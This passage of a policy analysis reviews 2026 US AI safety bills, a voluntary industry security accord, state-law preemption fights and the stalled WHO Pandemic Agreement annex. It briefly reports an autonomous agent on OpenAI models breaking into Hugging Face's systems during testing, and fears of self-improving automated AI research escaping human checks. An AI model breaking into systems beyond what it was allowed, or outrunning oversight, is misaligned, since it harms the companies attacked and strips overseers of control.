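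The administration and the companies shaped the accord together, and the case for it was mostly about security. The controls focus on cyber attacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force. The accord would be the easiest of these arrangements to undo, because a company can stop complying. Still, auditors who have spent a year inside these companies would be useful to future regulators.

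### Three proposals in Congress

Legislators have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
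| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

Under the SAFE AI Act, officials could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities. They could in effect forbid fully automated AI research, which some people fear would let AI improve itself faster than anyone could check it. But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

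The sponsors argue for their AI safety legislation on public safety grounds. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to critical infrastructure, national security and models that "hack other companies' systems". None of the three sponsors mentions future generations.

Jacobs was alluding to the past summer's incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system.

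Their bill shows what can go wrong when legislators write rules in a hurry. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it applies only to systems a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. An organisation with technical expertise could propose a one-paragraph fix.

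### Whether advocates changed the American bills

If advocates have won a victory, it most likely concerns state laws. As introduced in July by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the federal government would have taken over the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed for the most advanced models. Federal legislation can therefore undo the results of even a successful direct campaign at the state level.

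By September, groups including the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety were asking senators for binding standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that left states free to go further. On 19 November, Trahan proposed such a minimum, and none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws.

The advocates got much of what they asked for, but an election took place between their request and the new version. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Trahan may have wanted to protect state laws all along and stopped compromising once her party had won.

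The evidence is clearer that the argument about existential risk reached at least one senator. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years". He also praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. But he announced the MONITOR Act only after the summer's incidents, public warnings from the heads of AI companies, and the election. Years of briefings were not enough to make him act sooner, but they may have prepared him to act when the chance came, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

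*'Beyond our control'* in The Business Times reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has also called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories and a government power to halt development. Both ideas resemble parts of the SAFE AI Act. When safety campaigners, a leading company and several legislators all favour the same clause, no single campaigner can claim much attribution, in Hilton's sense, and each campaigner's counterfactual impact is probably even lower.

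None of these bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far. Trump prefers self-policing, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, so even if they all voted together, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

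Campaigners have more to gain at this stage from improving the draft than from demanding a vote. Beyer has asked experts and "safety leaders" for comments on it, and if a president signs a version in 2027 or 2029, much of the wording may well have been written this winter.

### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments can also adopt a measure against a specific danger and then fail to put it into effect. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of talks. No country can ratify it yet, because members postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from studying them.

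Under this annex, a country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Poorer countries fear that they would hand over the sequences and then be unable to buy the vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously. If nobody knew which company had used a sequence, it would be very hard to make that company share the benefits.

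The negotiators have also had trouble defining a "pathogen with pandemic potential". In September they were still discussing what the term covers and whether to add a non-exhaustive list, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The hypothetical biosafety agency had the same difficulty with its list of known species.

Governments missed their first May 2026 target for the annex and gave themselves another year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with what they called significant progress, and they plan three more rounds before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Some delegations told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes, but one of the Agreement's architects warns that delay is dangerous in Health Policy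 Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

WHO has appealed to the interests of both present and future people. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, says that the next pandemic "will not wait", and a WHO statement in July said the Agreement would strengthen preparedness "for future generations". Neither appeal has settled the dispute, because the negotiators already agree on preventing pandemics and disagree about who gets the vaccines. Future people have no obvious stake in whether Germany or Ghana gets them first.

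States dominate these talks, but campaigners are also present. Ramakrishnan writes for one of the groups involved, the Third World Network, which sides with developing countries. The network's demands closely match those countries' own, so it would be hard to show that it has changed their position.

The UN's AI panel could start work while governments still disagreed about its rules, because the resolution was vague enough to leave those disagreements for later. WHO's members also left their hardest disagreement for later, in an annex, but the rest of the Agreement can't take effect until they finish it. Sixty countries must then ratify the Agreement, which could easily take several more years. The members could have let the less disputed parts take effect first. A campaigner helping to draft a treaty might ask for a clause that allows this before asking for anything more ambitious.
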